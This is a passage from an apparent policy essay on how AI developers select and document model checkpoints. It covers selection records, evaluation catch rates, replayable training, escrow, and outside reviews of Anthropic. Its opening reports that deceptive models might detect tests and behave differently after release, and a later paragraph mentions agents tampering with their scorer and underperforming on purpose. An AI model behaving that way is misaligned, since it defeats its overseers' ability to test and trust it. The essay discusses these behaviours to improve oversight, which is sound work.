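Outside auditors may need access to a model's internals as well as its answers. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model that recognises tests could appear harmless in them and act differently after release. It wants auditors to be able to check the internals for signs that a model has recognised a test without saying so, and to alter the internal signals during a test.

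The developer also needs to know what fraction of bad models its test would catch. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test detects 60% of problems than if it detects 99%. The developer can estimate the catch rate by training models with deliberate faults and counting how many fail the test. If 18 of 20 fail, the best estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. In the example with independent candidates, the chance that a passing model is bad could therefore be anywhere from 0.3% to 8%. Deliberate faults may also be easier to detect than those that arise by accident.

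Even counting failures requires judgement because, as *Misalignment classifiers* notes, the same wrong answer could be an honest mistake by one model and deliberate underperformance by another. Some cases are clear, such as when an agent tampers with the program that scores it and can later explain that this broke the rules. A developer can measure error rates on such cases first, but those rates will be less informative about subtler misbehaviour.

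If the chosen candidate fails the separate audit, the developer may want to audit the runner-up. The audit then becomes part of the selection, so its results need the same correction for repeated attempts. The developer should reserve another set of scenarios for this case, or go back to training and find out why the first candidate failed.

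## Making the choice accountable

A selection record documents the candidates, the selection rule, the results and the reasons for the final choice, so that other people can judge that choice. If a developer's first two candidates fail and the third passes, the pass may mean very little, but outsiders can allow for this only if the developer says how many candidates it tried. Many other decisions leave no trace in the released model. For example, a developer may waive a threshold because the failure is trivial or because the launch date is close, and the released weights don't show which.

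### What goes into a selection record

The developer should record how many checkpoints, runs and weight averages it had, how many it scored, and why it left out the rest. Readers need these numbers to estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck.

It should also give the selection rule and the date when the developer fixed it. Checkpoints A, B and C from the earlier example each win under some sensible rule, so a developer who writes the rule after seeing the scores can justify any of them. Alongside the rule, the developer should state the assumptions about deployment, such as how much each held-out set counts and which uses none of the sets cover.

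The record should state how often the developer consulted each test set and for which decisions. It should also report results for the chosen checkpoint, the runner-up and the last checkpoint, so that readers can see what the developer gave up and whether selecting a checkpoint improved on keeping the last one.

The record should list any waived requirements and name the person who made the decision. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the AI industry group Frontier Model Forum, advises companies to separate the teams that test models from those that build them, and to make clear who is accountable for acting on the results. It also discusses how to decide which training runs to test more extensively. Some candidates therefore get fewer tests than others, and the record should identify them.

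Finally, the developer should record exactly which weights it released and what would make it withdraw them. OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update within about a day partly because the previous version was still available.

Here is a short invented specimen.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 24 checkpoints from one run, all scored. For 21 of them, another checkpoint was better on every set. Finalists: A (step 12,000, the last), B (step 9,000), C (step 5,000) |
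| Rule | Fixed on 2 March, before scoring: reject checkpoints below 55% on rare use, then take the highest plain average. If none passes, keep the current model |
| Deployment assumptions | The three sets matter equally. The product is unusable below 55% on rare use. No set covers voice messages |
| Sets consulted | Familiar: to choose the learning rate and to score all 24. Shifted and rare use: to score all 24. Sealed set: once, for B only, after the choice |
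| Results in % (familiar, shifted, rare use) | B: 88, 80, 58. Runner-up C: 76, 72, 66. Last checkpoint A: 94, 84, 50, below the threshold. B on the sealed set: 87, 79, 56 |
| Waivers | None |
| Decision | Head of product, 20 March, with the written agreement of the head of testing |
| Released model | Fingerprint of the weights file, system prompt version, list of tools |
| Withdrawal | Return to the previous model if B gets fewer than half of 200 sampled rare-use requests right, two weeks running |

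A customer can see from this that A had the best average and lost only because of the 55% threshold, and can ask why the developer chose 55%. If the rare-use set has 400 questions, B's score of 58% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so B's true accuracy might be below the threshold too. The withdrawal condition is also easy to check. If B's true accuracy stays at 58%, a weekly sample will fall below 50% about 1% of the time by chance, so two such weeks in a row would almost certainly mean something had changed.

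### Agaram's ten checkpoints

*Agaram 2.5B*, the October 2026 report on the Tamil model whose developers waived one identity item, contains a nearly complete selection record. It lists the score of every checkpoint the developers considered, so readers can apply the rule themselves.

| Step | Chat score (of 100) | Requirements failed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48.3 | Identity, crisis replies |
| 300 | 38.7 | Identity, crisis replies |
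| 400 | 40.7 | Identity |
| 500 | 42.7 | Identity |
| 600 | 43.3 | Identity |
| 700 (released) | 46.0 | One identity item |
| 800 | 42.0 | The same item |
| 900 | 45.3 | The same item |
| 1,000 | 45.0 | The same item |
| 1,029 (last) | 42.7 | The same item |

The rule is to choose the earliest eligible checkpoint within two points of the best chat score. With the one item waived, that is step 700. It would still be step 700 if the developers had waived the whole identity requirement, because steps 400 to 600 are more than two points behind. They would have had to waive the crisis requirement as well to get step 200 instead. The waiver therefore did not help them pick a favourite, but without it they could not have released any model.

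The report gives enough detail to show how noisy the scores are. When the language model that graded the replies scored the same 100 replies from an earlier checkpoint four times, it found 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. The developers treat gaps of a few points on sets this small as unresolved, including step 700's lead of 3.3 points over the last checkpoint. After choosing step 700, they compared the two checkpoints on their sealed prompts and found no clear preference. The 95% interval ran from 18.5 points in favour of the last checkpoint to 7 points in favour of step 700.

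A second rule governed the sealed test. For each of 100 prompts, the judge compared step 700's reply with an older model's, once in each order. The net preference is the share of judgments for step 700 minus the share against it. The developers required a net preference of at least +10 points, with an interval above zero, against each of two older models. Step 700 scored +30 against the model from their public preview (interval 14.5 to 45.0), but only +3 against a model they had trained for three passes over the data (−12.5 to 18.5). It failed the rule, but the first author released it anyway. The other evidence makes this defensible, since the three-pass model was much worse at translating into Tamil (47.6 against 56.9), although the sealed rule did not cover translation.

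The report lists both decisions among five departures from the written plans. The developers had also run a round of repair training after a pilot failed its test, written 100 sealed prompts instead of the planned 200, and chosen among several data mixtures without a written rule.

A chart in the report shows which decisions each test set influenced. For example, the model picked the right tool on all 25 tool prompts, but the chart shows that the developers had used those prompts to choose checkpoints, so the report doesn't treat the result as an independent test. Outsiders still can't check the chat scores, because the developers did not release the prompts, the replies or the judge's verdicts.

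### Paritok's behavioural tie-break

*Paritok-4B*, which presents a text-shortening model, had no such rule. It chose step 2,000 over step 2,200 mainly because of four tests on real workloads, even though step 2,200 had slightly better published scores.

The published scores came from 100 segments of code and could hardly have settled the choice. Of the 41 segments that the model should have deleted entirely, step 2,200 deleted 32% and step 2,000 deleted 24%, a difference of about three segments. Using other evidence to choose between checkpoints this close is sensible. However, the account of the choice gives only the name of the checkpoint that passed the four tests. It doesn't describe the tests or how badly the other checkpoints failed, so readers can't tell whether step 2,000 was clearly better or only slightly better.

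In rejecting the final checkpoint, the developers also noted that on one workload it had shortened protected text, such as the user's current task, more than other recent text, when it was meant to do the opposite. This reason looks weaker given the paper's training examples, in which the median protected segment kept 37.9% of its length and the median recent one 40.8%. The final checkpoint may have been copying its data. Readers can notice this only because the developers published both their reasons and their data. Without a written rule, though, nobody can check whether the developers had always planned to base the choice on the real workloads.

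### A training run that anyone can replay

Outsiders can check some claims without trusting the developer. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model from the company Gensyn for which others can repeat any step of pretraining and get exactly the same result.

Training normally can't be reproduced exactly on different chips, because computers round numbers as they add them and different chips add in different orders, which changes the last digits. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum, the order of the training data and the way the program draws random numbers. They publish a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which in practice changes whenever the file does. An auditor loads a checkpoint, replays the next step on an ordinary graphics card or even a laptop, and compares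 hashes.

One person can't check the whole run, because a single high-end data-centre chip would need about 2.4 years to repeat it at the speed Donaghy and colleagues report. They therefore want many people to check different steps. A partial check would probably reveal widespread cheating but could miss a small change. If someone slipped undisclosed data into one of the 80,957 steps, auditors who replayed a random 1% of the steps would have a 1% chance of finding it.

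A complete audit would prove that the stated data and code produced the released weights, but it wouldn't show why the developer chose that run. Donaghy and colleagues describe replacing earlier runs that became unstable after fixing the causes of the instability, but the hashes of the released run can't show how many other attempts there were. They also released the model from the planned end of training, so there was little choice of checkpoint to audit.

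For checkpoint selection, the roughly 800 saved checkpoints may be more useful than the hashes. A hospital could score them all on its own questions and see whether an earlier one would have suited it better. Model families such as Pythia already allow this without a replayable run.

Replayable training was about five times slower than training with standard software, and nearly seven times slower with a hash at every step. Partly for this reason, OPEN-1B was trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. It averaged 50.1 on ten standard tasks, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

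### Hashes, attested tests and escrow

Other proposals would let a company prove facts about a model while keeping the weights private. The company could publish a hash of the weights with each release. It could run its safety tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that signs a statement of which model and questions it processed. It could also place the weights in escrow with a third party, which would release them on a schedule agreed in advance, for example once public models are just as capable.

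| Measure | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | A file is exactly the one named in the record | Whether the developer tested that file or had a better one |
| Attested test run | This model gave these answers to these questions | How many other test runs the developer kept to itself |
| Escrowed weights | Outsiders can later repeat the tests on the same model | How any candidate outside the escrow would have done |
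| Replayable training | The stated data and code produced these weights | Why the developer chose this run and this checkpoint |

A hash is less useful for a model that people use over the internet, because they never see the file and the company could serve a different model from the one it hashed. If the company ran the model so that the same input always gave the same output, anyone who later received the escrowed copy could compare its answers with those users had saved. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that the model with the published hash produced a given answer before anyone receives the escrowed copy, and without revealing the weights.

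These measures all concern the released model, but a developer could extend them to the choice of checkpoint. It could publish a hash of every checkpoint as training saves it, and a hash of the selection rule before scoring begins. If the selection record later lists B as the checkpoint from step 9,000, chosen over 23 others, a reviewer with access to the files could confirm that all 24 existed before the scoring. Depositing the runner-up and the last checkpoint in escrow would let outsiders eventually repeat the comparison. Each checkpoint of a model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up about 64 gigabytes, which is cheap to keep.

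The developer could still leave an entire failed run off the list. Cryptography can't reveal that omission, so someone has to inspect the company's records, for instance by comparing the listed runs with its computing bills.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a group that evaluates AI models and their risks, has recently had this kind of access to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from its models as of July 2026, including one used only internally. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the part on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

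They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than someone with only the public version would have thought.

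For this review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say its comments changed none of their conclusions. According to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

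METR had closer access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside review can also lead a company to revise its case. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and said it expected changes to the public version.

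These reviews assess whether a company's models are dangerous, not whether it picked the right candidate. But reviewers with such access could check a selection record fairly easily. They could count the runs in the company's logs, confirm the date of the rule, and ask whether a candidate that failed a safety test had a sibling that passed.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document their key design choices, including the rationale and assumptions behind them, and to show the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Some open models are exempt. Choosing a checkpoint could count as a key design choice, but the Act doesn't say so. For the most capable models, companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 also report to the AI Office which model versions they release or use, which tests they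 ran, and why they consider the risks acceptable.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that replaces one checkpoint with a neighbouring one might argue that the change isn't substantial, even though closely related checkpoints can behave differently.

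Neither law explicitly requires developers to report how many candidates they considered or how the rejected ones performed. Developers can therefore leave an unused checkpoint that failed a safety test out of their reports. Companies could add the number of candidates tested and the number that failed in a few lines of the documents they already have to write.

### Secrecy, cost and rules that don't fit

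Companies may object that a selection record would help their competitors, and some of it would. A list of data mixtures with their scores, for example, would show competitors which mixtures worked best. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

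A selection record could work the same way, with a full version for reviewers and a public one that marks what is missing. SB 53 similarly lets companies remove trade secrets from their reports, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Much of a selection record would tell a competitor almost nothing, such as that a company tested 24 checkpoints, that two failed a deception test, and that it settled on its selection rule on 2 March.

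Cost is a weak objection to keeping a written record, though a strong one to making training replayable. The Agaram developers spent about $13,900 on computing and paid services for two models, and still published their rule, their scores and their departures from the rule. Most of the record's entries already exist in training logs and emails. The expensive part is testing the runner-up and the last checkpoint as thoroughly as the winner. When tests need human experts, a developer could reasonably limit this extra testing to the test sets that decided the choice.

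Publishing the rule can also invite gaming, because staff who know which benchmark decides the choice may train for it. The developer could avoid this by publishing only a hash of the rule at first and revealing the text after the release. But the developer could hash several rules and later reveal whichever one picked its favourite checkpoint, so a reviewer should receive every hash and count them. Keeping some of the test questions sealed from the training team also helps prevent gaming.

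The most serious difficulty is that a rule written in advance may fit badly once the results arrive. No Agaram checkpoint met all the requirements, and Paritok's developers might have regretted a rule that bound them to their published scores. Following a bad rule could mean releasing a worse model. Developers should therefore be free to depart from their rule, provided they record which checkpoint it would have picked, which one they released, who decided, and what those people knew at the time. Over several releases, readers can then see how often the rule determines the choice. If a developer waives the same requirement nearly every time, it should rewrite the requirement or start training models that meet it.
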